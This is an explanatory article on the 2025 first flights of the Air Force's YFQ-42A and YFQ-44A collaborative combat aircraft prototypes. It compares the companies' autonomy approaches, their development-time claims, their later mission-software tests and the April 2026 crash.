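# The 2025 first flights of the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototypes

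## What were the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A built for?

The YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A are jet-powered fighter prototypes that fly without a pilot aboard. General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, the California company that makes the Predator and Reaper drones, developed the YFQ-42A. Anduril Industries, a younger, venture-backed California defense company, developed the YFQ-44A. Both aircraft were developed for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program, which aims to fly uncrewed jets alongside crewed fighters, under the command of the fighters' pilots. The aircraft themselves are also called CCAs. The two prototypes first flew in California in 2025, and both companies received production contracts on 17 June 2026.

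### What a CCA adds to a fighter formation

Stealth fighters such as the F-22 and F-35 avoid radar partly by carrying their missiles inside the fuselage, which limits how many they can take. Missiles under the wings would add firepower but compromise stealth. Pilots have asked for more missiles than the internal bays hold, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First CCA Takes Flight*, and the Air Force's solution is the CCA, a separate aircraft that carries extra missiles and fires them when the fighter pilot directs it to. Some of the added radar exposure then presumably falls on the CCA, which has no crew. Air Force photographs from April 2026 show a YFQ-44A with inert munitions under its wings. Their shape and markings match the AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, according to the magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*.

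The Air Force also wanted more aircraft at a lower price. Its fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, in part because combat aircraft cost so much to develop, buy and operate, while China's long-range missiles and air defenses have made control of the air harder to win. Air Force officials estimated that a CCA might cost roughly a third as much as a crewed fighter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. At that price, the service could buy more aircraft, overwhelm an opponent's defenses and give enemy pilots more to worry about. The Air Force calls this "affordable mass." Its figure of 1,000 CCAs was a planning assumption rather than an order, based on two for each of about 500 advanced crewed fighters.

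A CCA saves money on the airframe, which needs no life support, and officials expect to save more by rarely flying it, because software doesn't need frequent flights to stay proficient as human pilots do. *DAF begins ground testing for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, selects Beale AFB* (Castillo, 2025) described a planned unit at Beale Air Force Base in California that would keep CCAs ready to deploy worldwide but fly them as little as possible, with far fewer airmen than other aircraft need. The savings are hard for outsiders to check because the Air Force kept the costs classified when it signed the production contracts. In Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026), Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the service's fighter acquisition, said only that it was beating its goal of a CCA for less than a third of the cost of an F-35.

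The Air Force also wants to expose fewer pilots to danger. According to Australian Aviation's *US Air Force taps Anduril, General Atomics for loyal wingman fleet* (2026), CCAs will accompany aircraft including the F-47, a crewed fighter still in development. They could also gather intelligence, conduct electronic warfare and strike ground targets, although the first CCAs had a narrower job.

### Increment 1 and the choice of two companies

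The Air Force divided the program into increments so that it could field a first aircraft early and change its requirements for the next. Increment 1 is mainly for air-to-air combat. In 2025 the service planned to order more than 100 Increment 1 aircraft over five years and to have a usable force by the end of the decade.

Five companies received initial design contracts in early 2024. On 24 April of that year, the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to continue, over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril and General Atomics to Develop New Collaborative Combat Aircraft*. The other three lost the funding to build and fly prototypes, but they stayed in a pool of more than 20 companies that could bid for later work, including production of Increment 1, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force exercises two Collaborative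 Combat Aircraft option awards*. The Air Force considered all three again before it awarded the production contracts in 2026.

Anduril and General Atomics had to deliver "production representative test articles," which follow the design each company intends to manufacture, rather than experimental aircraft built only to prove an idea. What testers learn about a prototype's speed, handling or upkeep should therefore hold for the aircraft the Air Force later buys. The match need not be exact. Helfrich told reporters in June 2026 that both designs had "evolved" since the prototypes to meet operational needs, yet remained "fundamentally the same aircraft." The approach saves time if the design is sound, because there is no second development phase to wait for. If testers find a serious flaw, the company has to correct it in a design it is already preparing to build in quantity.

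The Air Force named the aircraft in March 2025. In its designations, Y marks a prototype, F a fighter and Q an uncrewed aircraft. The numbers 42 and 44 are design numbers, and the final A marks the first version. The Y is dropped when an aircraft enters production, so the production models are the FQ-42A and FQ-44A. These were the first uncrewed aircraft to carry the Air Force's F. General David Allvin, then the service's chief of staff, conceded that this "may be just symbolic," in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force designates two Mission Design Series for collaborative combat aircraft*, but he wanted the F because it put the aircraft in the same category as the jets they would accompany.

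Ground testing began that May. Engineers tested the engines, the avionics, the links to the ground control equipment and how well the autonomy software worked with the airframe. Air Force photographs from that period show a YFQ-42A at Poway, near San Diego, where General Atomics has its factory, and a YFQ-44A in a test chamber at Costa Mesa, where Anduril is based. Allvin said the tests were meant to reduce integration risk before flight.

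### Where the two designs came from

Both aircraft began as designs for jobs other than carrying missiles for fighter pilots. The YFQ-42A derives from the XQ-67A, which General Atomics built for the Air Force Research Laboratory as an "Off-Board Sensing Station," an uncrewed aircraft for carrying sensors. The XQ-67A first flew on 28 February 2024 from the company's airfield at Gray Butte, near Palmdale (Castrejon, *AFRL's XQ-67A makes 1st successful flight*). The laboratory wanted to test a manufacturing method as much as the aircraft itself. Borrowing terms from biology, its engineers call a common chassis the "genus," from which a manufacturer can build different "species" for different jobs without starting again each time. The YFQ-42A is one of these species. The XQ-67A favored endurance over speed and maneuverability, which is unusual for the basis of a fighter.

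The YFQ-42A's software and airframe come from different aircraft, which has caused some confusion. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Marks Another Aviation First With YFQ-42A CCA Flight Testing* (2025) credits the "autonomy core" to more than five years of flights on the MQ-20 Avenger, an older and larger jet drone that the company owns. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* names the Avenger as the aircraft behind the YFQ-42A, but General Atomics and the Congressional Research Service both trace the airframe to the XQ-67A.

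The YFQ-44A goes back to Fury, a design that Blue Force Technologies, a small North Carolina firm, had been developing since 2019, according to Anduril (2023). The Air Force wanted an uncrewed jet that could imitate enemy aircraft in fighter pilot training, and Fury was first meant for that role. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL program advances unmanned air system used for training U.S. fighter pilots* describes the resulting contract, initially worth $9 million, with options for up to four aircraft. Blue Force got as far as wind-tunnel tests of the propulsion system and a critical design review, the point at which a design is detailed enough to build. In 2023 the Air Force cancelled the requirement and dropped Fury. Anduril bought Blue Force that September. Anduril's chief strategy officer, Chris Brose, spoke of interest in "CCA-like" capabilities but would not say what the company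 planned to bid, according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Buys Advanced UAV Jet Designer Blue Force Technologies*.

Anduril announced that the YFQ-44A flew 556 days after development began, a figure that Cushman (2025), in *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight*, attributes to Jason Levin, the company's senior vice president of engineering for the program. Counting back from 31 October 2025 gives 23 April 2024, the day before the Air Force announced its selection. The figure thus measures the time from contract to flight, which was short for a fighter program, but leaves out the work on Fury from 2019 onward. General Atomics' claim to have built and flown its aircraft in "just over a year" also leaves out earlier work, because its XQ-67A was already flying when the contract arrived.

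### The planned tests

The Air Force planned for the companies to fly their own aircraft first, to show that each was airworthy and behaved as the simulations predicted. The 412th Test Wing at Edwards Air Force Base in California would evaluate the aircraft independently, and the Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada would work out how to use a CCA in combat. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (2025) describes this division of labor and adds that a dedicated test force at Edwards, which grew out of the F-22 test force, handles CCAs together with F-22 upgrades and the F-47.

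The independent evaluation matters because government testers, unlike the company, have nothing to sell. A company-led flight is weaker evidence because the firm that plans and conducts it, and provides most of the public description of it, also wants the production contract.

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, commander of the Experimental Operations Unit, told a conference panel in February 2026 that the unit's task was to "discover" how best to use CCAs, and that many of its ideas were still on the whiteboard. His remarks appear in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). In a conventional program, operational crews receive an aircraft after the engineers have largely finished with it, often ten or more years after the program began. Jensen's unit worked alongside the companies' engineers and the Edwards testers from the prototype stage,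 so the three kinds of testing overlapped. The unit first ran YFQ-44A sorties itself in April 2026 at Edwards, where its airmen loaded weapons and maintained the aircraft alongside Anduril's technicians.

### One sortie, from takeoff to landing

The two first flights differed most in how far each aircraft flew itself. The terms for this are easy to confuse, but a later flight helps explain them. *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a YFQ-44A flight on 24 February 2026 that used two different sets of mission software. The April flights at Edwards show most clearly what the operator does on the ground, and together with the February flight they illustrate a complete sortie.

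An operator uploads a mission plan from a ruggedized laptop and gives the command to start. The flight autonomy software then taxis the aircraft, takes off, holds a course and lands. The company that built the airframe also supplies this software, because the software has to work closely with the controls that keep the aircraft safe. In February the YFQ-44A took off and flew itself to a designated point.

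There a second kind of software, mission autonomy, came on. It is separate from flight autonomy and turns a human's orders into tactical behavior; Jensen called it "essentially the pilot in the seat." If a fighter pilot orders a CCA to guard an area of airspace, mission autonomy determines where to go and when to turn, and flight autonomy makes the turn safely. The February flight first used Hivemind, from the software company Shield AI, to complete a series of test tasks. Anduril's own mission autonomy, Lattice, then replaced it in midair and repeated the tasks, and the aircraft flew home and landed.

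Throughout such a flight the operator is "on the loop," watching and able to step in or send new orders, but not steering. The aircraft is semi-autonomous because its own software follows a plan or brief commands and makes the constant small corrections to heading, height and speed. If a person on the ground had made those corrections over the same route, the YFQ-44A would have been remotely piloted. A human is responsible for the flight in both cases, and the two can look identical from outside the aircraft.

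In combat, another pilot would often give the orders. Test crews have tried this with an F-22 and a stand-in for the CCA. The fighter pilot tapped commands on a tablet, a data link carried them to the mission autonomy, and the tablet showed whether the uncrewed aircraft was doing what the pilot asked. Helfrich told the February panel that pilots wanted to see and control everything when they first tried the interface, but asked for less information and gave broader orders as they got used to it. Jensen expected control of one CCA to pass among many people during a mission, potentially dozens.

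The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA, makes it possible to swap one mission program for another in midair. It is a government-owned standard for the connection between mission autonomy and the aircraft. A software company that follows it can write mission autonomy for an aircraft it did not build, and the aircraft's manufacturer then joins the two. The standard also keeps tactical software separate from safety-critical software, so a company can change the tactics without reassessing whether the aircraft is safe to fly. The commercial benefit is at least as important to the Air Force, which can replace a disappointing software supplier and keep the jet.

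Estimates of how easily the parts can be swapped vary with what is being swapped. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says* (Taylor, 2025) cites an Air Force colonel who said that replacing an operator interface in the laboratory had once taken four months and now took under five hours. Moving mission autonomy to a new type of aircraft takes weeks, Shield AI's Ben Bradley told Air & Space Forces Magazine in early 2026. At that time, his company had run Hivemind on General Atomics' YFQ-42A only in simulation, because the Air Force had paired Shield AI with Anduril for the flight tests and chosen a rival program, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick, for the YFQ-42A. Sidekick first flew the YFQ-42A in February 2026, about six months after the aircraft's first flight.

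## When and where did each aircraft first fly, and what was disclosed?

The YFQ-42A first flew about nine weeks before the YFQ-44A. The Air Force and General Atomics announced the YFQ-42A's flight on 27 August 2025, and the Air Force announced the YFQ-44A's flight on 31 October, the day it happened. Neither announcement named an airfield. Reporters worked out both locations, though with more certainty for one than the other.

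### The YFQ-42A in August

General Atomics began ground tests of the YFQ-42A on 7 May and planned to fly it that summer, according to *GA-ASI Moves Into Ground Testing of New YFQ-42A CCA* (2025). It met that target, but the exact day is slightly uncertain. On 27 August the company wrote that the aircraft was "now conducting flight testing," but the first flight could have been a week earlier. The Air Force didn't give the day either. The date of the first flight was not immediately clear, according to The War Zone's *YFQ-42 'Fighter Drone' Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown For The First Time* (2025).

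Air & Space Forces Magazine and *GA-ASI Notches First U.S. Air Force CCA Flight Test* (Everstine, 2025) both reported that the aircraft first flew on 27 August. Everstine's article also carried an Air Force photograph of the takeoff, with the same date in its caption. The flight probably took place that day, although both outlets may have mistaken the day of the announcement for the day of the flight.

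The location is less certain. One version of the U.S. Air Force's release gives only a "Southern California test location," and another gives just "a California test location." According to GovExec's *General Atomics' collaborative combat aircraft notches first flight*, which cites no source for this, the aircraft took off from Gray Butte, the General Atomics airfield east of Palmdale. Before the flight, unnamed sources had told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the aircraft would use Gray Butte. Four weeks after the flight, Air Force Times' *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* (2025) still described the site as "unidentified."

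Gray Butte is still the best guess for where the YFQ-42A first flew. General Atomics had already flown the aircraft's predecessor, the XQ-67A, from there. The company also later flew the YFQ-42A from its own property, since one crashed at its California airport in April 2026 (Defense One, 2026).

### Why the YFQ-44A flew later

Anduril had also aimed to fly in summer 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *First flight of Anduril CCA likely in mid-October* (2025). It had missed that target by 22 September, the date of an annual defense conference near Washington where Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told reporters that the aircraft should fly in mid-October. A spokesman then called the timeline fluid, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril's CCA Within 'Spitting Distance' of 1st Flight, Firm Says* (2025).

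Nobody at the conference conceded a missed deadline. Diem Salmon, Anduril's vice president for air dominance and strike, attributed the delay to unfinished software but said the company was "well ahead of the program schedule." She was evidently referring to an Air Force deadline later than the public target, but she didn't say what it was, so her claim was hard to check.

The federal government shut down on 1 October, and the Defense Department furloughed many of its civilian employees. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Flight of Anduril CCA Likely Delayed by Government Shutdown* reports that Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said the following week that this would "certainly" delay the flight. He told reporters that Anduril had delivered the aircraft in the summer and that the Air Force was now running rigorous ground tests, including fueling it, taxiing it at low and high speed, and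 mounting and removing weapons. By Luckey's account the aircraft was ready and waiting on the government, although Salmon had described it as waiting on Anduril's own programmers. They spoke more than two weeks apart, so they could both have been right.

Luckey soon retracted the remark. He said he had meant that a longer shutdown could affect the schedule, but "we haven't actually seen that yet." An Air Force official told reporters the same day that the shutdown had not affected the program and that the service had recalled furloughed staff who worked on critical testing, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force shields CCA drone wingman program from effects of government shutdown* (2025).

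The aircraft flew on 31 October, about two weeks after Meink's date, with the government still shut down. The shutdown can't explain the missed summer target, because it had not yet begun, but it might have caused part of the final two-week delay. The official's statement implies that some of the program's staff were away from work at first, and the Air Force had an interest in playing down any disruption. But Meink had only hoped to meet his date, his spokesman had qualified it before the shutdown started, and software problems could easily have caused another two weeks of delay. In June 2026, Defense One attributed the delay to Anduril's push for semi-autonomous software and didn't mention the shutdown.

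### The YFQ-44A at Victorville

The Air Force again disclosed only a California test location and withheld the time of day. The best evidence for where the aircraft flew is a set of photographs in The War Zone's *Anduril's YFQ-44 Fury 'Fighter' Drone Has Flown (Updated)*, supplied by a reader on the day of the flight. They show the YFQ-44A in the air at Southern California Logistics Airport in Victorville, with two L-29 Delfins nearby. These Cold War training jets from Czechoslovakia were acting as chase planes, crewed aircraft that follow a test aircraft to observe it up close.

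Two other reports agree on the airport. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril's CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously* reports that Anduril flew the aircraft from its own facilities there, and adds that the site is the former George Air Force Base, close to Edwards. Everstine's *Anduril's YFQ-44A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Takes Flight* also reports that it took off from Victorville. Only Mobility Engineering Technology's *Anduril Completes First Semi-Autonomous Flight of CCA Prototype* differs, placing the testing at "an Air Force research facility," which is probably a mistake, given the photographs.

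The Air Force didn't say where the flight ended. Anduril's Jason Levin told a conference in early 2026 that the aircraft "came back and landed all on its own," according to Aerospace America's *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury's History-Making Flight and What Comes Next*. So it presumably landed at Victorville too.

### What officials said and what they withheld

In August, Air Force officials mostly emphasized speed. Meink said the program had gone from concept to flight "in record time" and that this proved the service could "deliver combat capability at speed." Allvin, the chief of staff, said the service was "not just moving fast" but "learning fast." The first flight did not prove that the service could deliver combat capability, since the YFQ-42A had yet to carry a weapon or fly with its mission autonomy software.

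Lieutenant Colonel Ben Gilliand, who directed the CCA test force at Edwards, said the flight reflected collaboration between General Atomics and the 412th Test Wing. His remark suggests that government testers had some part in the company-led flight, though he didn't describe their role. David Alexander, president of General Atomics' aeronautics business, called the flight "an incredible achievement" and praised the Air Force for its vision. Levin congratulated General Atomics and said that Anduril would begin flight testing soon.

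In October, Meink said the YFQ-44A's flight showed how competition "drives innovation and accelerates delivery," and that the two aircraft were now producing "hard data" to shape requirements, but none of that data was public. Neither the Air Force nor General Atomics gave a duration, altitude or speed when announcing the YFQ-42A's first flight, or described what the aircraft did between takeoff and landing. In September, Alexander declined to tell Breaking Defense how many times the aircraft had flown since, but said the early flights had led mostly to small software changes and no major redesign.

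Levin likewise wouldn't tell reporters on 31 October how long the YFQ-44A had flown, how Anduril had configured it or whether the flight had exposed any problems, according to Breaking Defense's *Anduril drone wingman prototype makes first flight, Air Force says*. Defense Daily's *YFQ-44A Has First Flight, Anduril Planning for Weapons Shot Next Year* notes that photographs appear to show a pod under the aircraft. When a reporter asked whether the flight had gone as planned, Levin declined to go into detail and said only that his team was "very excited."

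Levin was more willing to draw conclusions. "We've shown the airplane works," he said on the same call, and he said the same of the autonomy. The photographs confirm that the aircraft flew and show no sign of a problem. But Levin didn't give enough detail for outsiders to tell whether "works" meant a single circuit of the airfield or an hour of maneuvers.

### How fast was the development?

Officials and the companies measured development time from different starting points, so their figures are hard to compare. The clearest common starting point is 24 April 2024, when the U.S. Air Force announced the awards to build and fly the prototypes. General Atomics took 490 days from then to first flight, if the YFQ-42A flew on 27 August 2025, and Anduril took 555 days with the YFQ-44A.

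| Claim | Who made it | Starting point given | Time from the April 2024 award |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Less than two years" (both aircraft) | Air Force | "Program launch" or "concept" | About 16 and 18 months |
| "16 months" (YFQ-42A) | Meink | Contract award | 16 months and 3 days |
| "Just over a year" (YFQ-42A) | Alexander | None | 16 months and 3 days |
| "15 months" (YFQ-42A) | General Atomics, in 2026 | Contract award | 16 months and 3 days |
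| 556 days (YFQ-44A) | Levin | "Clean-sheet design" | 555 days |

Meink's figure, which he posted on social media, is accurate when counted from the contract, though he also called it the time from "concept to flight." Alexander's understates the time by about four months. The 15-month figure comes from General Atomics' *U.S Air Force Awards GA-ASI Production Contract for FQ-42A CCA*, which dates the flight only to August 2025. A loose count is the simpler explanation for it, though 15 full months would fit a flight before 24 August.

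The Air Force's "less than two years" depends on when the program began. When the U.S. Air Force announced the April 2024 awards, Frank Kendall, then its secretary, said that just over two years had passed since it made public its intention to pursue CCAs. The YFQ-42A flew nearly three and a half years after that disclosure. The claim fits better if the program began with the first design contracts. By the time of the award, General Atomics had completed a six-month initial phase and passed a preliminary design review, according to the company's *GA-ASI Selected to Build CCA for AFLCMC* (2024). It must therefore have started that phase in the second half of 2023, some months before January 2024, when, according to Aerospace America, the Air Force chose its first five companies. General Atomics also already had a reviewed design on the day the 490 days began.

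### Was the YFQ-44A a clean-sheet design?

Levin made the strongest claim, writing that 556 days from "clean-sheet design to wheels-up" was "faster than any major fighter aircraft program in recent history." By the same measure, General Atomics was more than two months faster. Anduril could exclude the YFQ-42A from the comparison because it was derived from the XQ-67A, but then the history of Anduril's own aircraft would also be relevant.

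A clean-sheet design is one that engineers start afresh rather than adapt from an existing aircraft. DFJ Growth, an Anduril investor, defines the term strictly as "no reuse of existing airframe, product, or codebase" in *Anduril's YFQ-44A Begins Flight Testing for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* (2025). It is doubtful that the YFQ-44A meets that standard, because Blue Force Technologies had settled the basic shape of Fury well before 2022. It was to be about 20 feet long, with a 17-foot wingspan, a single engine and an air intake under the fuselage. Blue Force had also built an "iron bird," a welded steel rig for testing how real actuators and computers work together before the aircraft exists. When Anduril bought the firm in 2023, a former Blue Force executive said that Fury's expected size and performance had not changed. These details come from The War Zone's *The Rise Of Fury*.

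Anduril bases its case on the work Blue Force had not done. Blue Force had a design and a test rig but had not flown a Fury, so Anduril still had to do the detailed engineering, build the aircraft and write software that could fly it. Levin said in September 2025 that the software "had to be clean-sheet" to make the aircraft semi-autonomous. Anduril had drawn on its work for other products with similar software, he said, but a CCA demanded more rigor and complexity. He also said that the preliminary design review took place in 2024 and ground testing a year later. The War Zone's *Anduril's Fury Will Take Off For The First Time* (2025) includes these remarks and also reports that Anduril had kept using the iron bird.

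Levin conceded more at the conference in early 2026, recalling that Anduril had entered the competition with "just" the idea of an airplane, and that Blue Force had an outline of one but lacked the software and scale to develop it. "Clean-sheet" therefore fairly describes much of the software and perhaps the detailed engineering, but not the aircraft as a whole. In February 2026 Anduril repeated the 556-day figure without the "clean-sheet" phrase, counting from its selection in April 2024, in a release carried by ASDNews as *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026).

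## How much did each aircraft fly itself?

A person on the ground flew General Atomics' YFQ-42A on its first flight in August 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A flew itself along a preplanned route on its first flight that October, while an operator watched. The flights differed partly because the companies disagreed about what to test first, and partly because General Atomics already had the equipment to fly a jet by remote control, while Anduril would have had to build it.

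### Who or what was in control

C. Mark Brinkley, a General Atomics spokesman, confirmed in September 2025 that the YFQ-42A's early flights had not been semi-autonomous, according to Defense One's *Anduril blames CCA delay on push for 'semi-autonomous' first flight* (2025). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the aircraft had flown "operated from a ground station." In August, a reader could easily have assumed that software had flown it, because FlightGlobal reported that the autonomy software General Atomics had developed on the Avenger "now powers the YFQ-42A."

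General Atomics didn't say who controlled each phase of the flight, so the YFQ-42A column below relies partly on what the company's president, David Alexander, told Breaking Defense about its usual practice: "we manually fly every first flight." Anduril gave more detail about the YFQ-44A.

| Phase | YFQ-42A | YFQ-44A |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Probably a person on the ground | Software, after a button press |
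| Takeoff | A person on the ground | Software, after a button press |
| Route | A person on the ground; route undisclosed | Software, on a pre-planned route; details undisclosed |
| Throttle | Probably a person on the ground | Software |
| Landing | A person on the ground | Software, possibly after another button press |

The chief test pilot has flown almost all of the company's first flights. Alexander said manual flying gives engineers extra feedback, particularly on how an aircraft handles on the ground, so a person probably taxied the YFQ-42A too.

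The pilot steered the YFQ-42A manually throughout its first flight, but software still played a part. The aircraft has fly-by-wire controls, according to *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026). A computer turns each command into movements of the control surfaces and limits any command that would take the aircraft beyond what it can safely do. General Atomics hasn't said how many of these limits were active on the first flight.

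An Anduril spokesperson told Cushman that the YFQ-44A's operator launched the flight with a button and that the aircraft "executed the flightpath and landed on its own." Levin wrote that it also adjusts its own throttle and "returns to land at the push of a button." One press may have started the whole sequence, or the operator may have pressed a second button for the return. Anduril hasn't said whether the operator intervened.

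This account comes entirely from Anduril, and photographs of the flight can't show who was in control. It is still believable, because Levin had said in September that the company had no ground station that would let a person take off and land the aircraft. By then the YFQ-44A was taxiing by itself. Salmon told The War Zone that operators pressed a button and the aircraft went to its designated points and came back.

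### Why the companies chose differently

Alexander said General Atomics could have made a semi-autonomous first flight but preferred to start collecting data sooner. "Don't put off learning one day," he told Breaking Defense. With a person flying, engineers could study the airframe before they relied on the automatic modes. Brinkley compared making the first flight automatic to sending a baby from the crib to a marathon. Alexander expected the YFQ-42A to be "back into full, semi-autonomous flight" within half a dozen flights.

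Salmon argued that Anduril should tackle autonomy first because it was the hard part of a CCA. A manual flight would have come sooner but left that work undone, while an automatic one would let the company "leapfrog the overall test plan." She said Anduril was trying to field a useful aircraft quickly, not racing to make the first flight.

Levin gave a more practical reason, which was that Anduril would have had to develop a ground station for takeoff and landing to fly the YFQ-44A manually. He called this "a step backwards" because the company never meant to operate the aircraft that way. General Atomics had spent decades adding automation to remotely piloted drones, so it already had the equipment and a pilot used to working with it. Each company therefore chose the method that required less new work. Levin said that a semi-autonomous first flight was not a firm Air Force requirement, so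 the companies were free to choose.

Anduril's choice probably delayed its first flight, because the unfinished software that Salmon blamed was for flying automatically. Levin explained that engineers first tested the software in detailed simulations, but when they installed it on real hardware "there's always something that maybe didn't match correctly." They then had to correct the software and check it again.

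Levin also blamed the missing ground station, which left Anduril without a fallback. General Atomics could fly with unfinished automation because a person could control takeoff and landing, but Anduril had to wait until its software could handle the whole flight. Anduril's aircraft first flew on 31 October, 65 days after the likely date of General Atomics' first flight. Three days later, General Atomics revealed that a second YFQ-42A had flown, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *General Atomics Flies Second CCA, Announces New Ground-Attack Drone*.

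Other factors may account for some of those 65 days. Anduril had designed and built the aircraft in parallel with the software, and the Air Force ran its own ground tests before the flight. Neither has published a schedule that separates the software work from other work.

### Earlier automatic first flights

Some aircraft could already take off and land automatically, as The War Zone pointed out. Northrop Grumman's Global Hawk and General Atomics' Reaper could do both to varying degrees. Anduril's narrower claim was that a newly designed aircraft would do so on its first flight. "I don't know if there's any aircraft that have really done that," Levin said.

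The Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, flew itself on its first flight 27 years earlier, on 28 February 1998. It taxied itself into position at Edwards Air Force Base, where a pilot in a ground station clicked a takeoff button, according to Northrop Grumman's *Global Hawk turns 20* (2018). USIS Washington File's *DOD Press Release on First Flight of Global Hawk* (1998) reports that the aircraft performed the entire 56-minute flight from its mission plan, including the landing, while people on the ground monitored it. It followed a bow-tie-shaped track and climbed as high as 32,000 feet, according to the same release, which is more informative about that flight than anything Anduril released about the YFQ-44A's first flight.

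Boeing had also used much of the same method on two newer aircraft. Its MQ-25, a refueling drone for aircraft carriers, taxied and took off autonomously in 2019, then flew a planned route during a two-hour flight, according to the U.S. Navy's *Unmanned Refueling Aircraft Passes First Test Flight* (2019). The company's Loyal Wingman, developed with the Australian air force to accompany crewed aircraft, followed a planned route at different speeds on its first flight, according to Boeing (2021).

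Anduril has a better case if the comparison is limited to fighters. The Global Hawk was designed for long, steady flights at high altitude. A fighter has to turn hard and change speed quickly, which makes its flight software harder to write. After the YFQ-44A flew, Levin wrote that no textbook explained how to develop and test "semi-autonomous fighter aircraft". But Anduril hasn't said that the YFQ-44A maneuvered hard on its first flight, so that flight may have required no more of its software than the Global Hawk's first flight did.

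### What Anduril's flight demonstrated

In its announcement, much of which Mobility Engineering Technology reprinted, Anduril said that the aircraft follows a mission plan and manages its own throttle. It then said that the weapon system "identifies targets and commands effects." "Effects" is military shorthand for the results of an attack, whether by missile or by electronic jamming. Both descriptions are in the present tense, so a reader could take the second as an account of the flight.

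There is no public evidence that the YFQ-44A searched for a target that day. According to The War Zone, Levin told reporters that the aircraft had flown with Anduril's flight autonomy software, but he wouldn't discuss what mission autonomy it might carry later. If Anduril's account is accurate, the flight showed that the aircraft could take off, follow a plan and land under the software's control. The claims about targets described what the company was building the aircraft to do.

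On that call, Levin said Anduril had "shown the autonomy works," then listed autonomy among the things it still had to prove, along with speed, maneuverability, stealth and weapons, Breaking Defense reported. He probably meant flight autonomy in the first case and mission autonomy in the second.

In *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026), Shield AI similarly distinguishes its Hivemind software, which it says can respond to unexpected conditions, from "traditional autopilots that simply follow preplanned routes." Shield AI has a product to sell, but the distinction is useful. From what Anduril disclosed, the YFQ-44A's first flight was closer to the work of a capable autopilot than to that of a fighter pilot.

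### Mission autonomy in February 2026

YFQ-42As had made push-button takeoffs and landings by 12 February 2026, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026). General Atomics had added the capability Anduril started with. The company didn't give the date of the first such takeoff or the number of manual flights before it, so Alexander's forecast of half a dozen is impossible to check.

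The same release described a test that month as the aircraft's "first semi-autonomous airborne mission." General Atomics evidently used the term to mean a flight with mission autonomy, whereas Anduril had used it to mean a flight without a stick and throttle. By Anduril's definition, a YFQ-42A that took off at the push of a button and flew its own route would already have been semi-autonomous.

In the February test, an operator switched on Collins's Sidekick software from a ground console and sent a series of commands, which the aircraft carried out for more than four hours. General Atomics reported high accuracy but didn't list the commands or mention any opponent, real or simulated. The test was good evidence that another company's software could direct the aircraft through the government's A-GRA standard, but much weaker evidence that the software could direct it in combat.

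The YFQ-44A followed on 24 February, switching from Hivemind to Lattice in midair. Shield AI reported that Hivemind had completed every required test, including midair mission changes and some "initial operational behaviors," which the company didn't describe. Colonel Helfrich presented the switch as evidence that the Air Force could change software quickly. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the service was not considering Lattice for Increment 1 at the time, so the flight mattered more as a test of the standard than of Lattice.

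General Atomics had made a similar switch in 2025, when an Avenger changed in flight between Hivemind and the company's own TacACE software. Anduril's switch went further because it used a CCA prototype.

These dates offer some support for Salmon's prediction that Anduril would catch up. The YFQ-44A made a mission autonomy flight 116 days after its first flight, while the YFQ-42A took more than five months. Anduril was about nine weeks behind at first flight and still 12 to 23 days behind at this stage, depending on when in early February the Sidekick test took place.

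The order in which the companies tested their aircraft may not be the reason. The Air Force had chosen the mission autonomy for each aircraft, and if General Atomics had to wait for Sidekick, its earlier start would have given it less of an advantage, regardless of how it made its first flight.

### The April 2026 crash

A YFQ-42A crashed at about 1 p.m. on 6 April 2026, after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. The aircraft was a total loss. Nobody was hurt, and General Atomics stopped flying the type while it investigated, according to its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026).

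The company and the Air Force reviewed the accident together and traced it to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft," according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), published on 21 May. Engineers changed the software, and the Air Force and the company cleared the aircraft to fly. Flights had resumed the day before the announcement, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026), after a pause of just over six weeks.

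Alexander told Trimble that the fault was in a new autopilot designed for a fighter. The company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties, but those were on long-endurance drones that don't maneuver hard. The new one had flown about 43 times. It had to allow sharp turns without overstressing the airframe, and to adjust its commands for speed, because the same movement of a control surface has more effect on a faster aircraft.

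Trimble describes it as a "non-linear inversion" autopilot, which runs a mathematical model of the aircraft backward to calculate the control movements that should produce a desired turn or climb. Those movements depend on the aircraft's weight and balance. A heavier aircraft needs more lift for the same maneuver, and if the center of gravity is farther back, the nose responds more sharply to the same control movement. An autopilot with the wrong values can move the controls too much or too little. General Atomics hasn't said which happened, or whether the takeoff was automatic.

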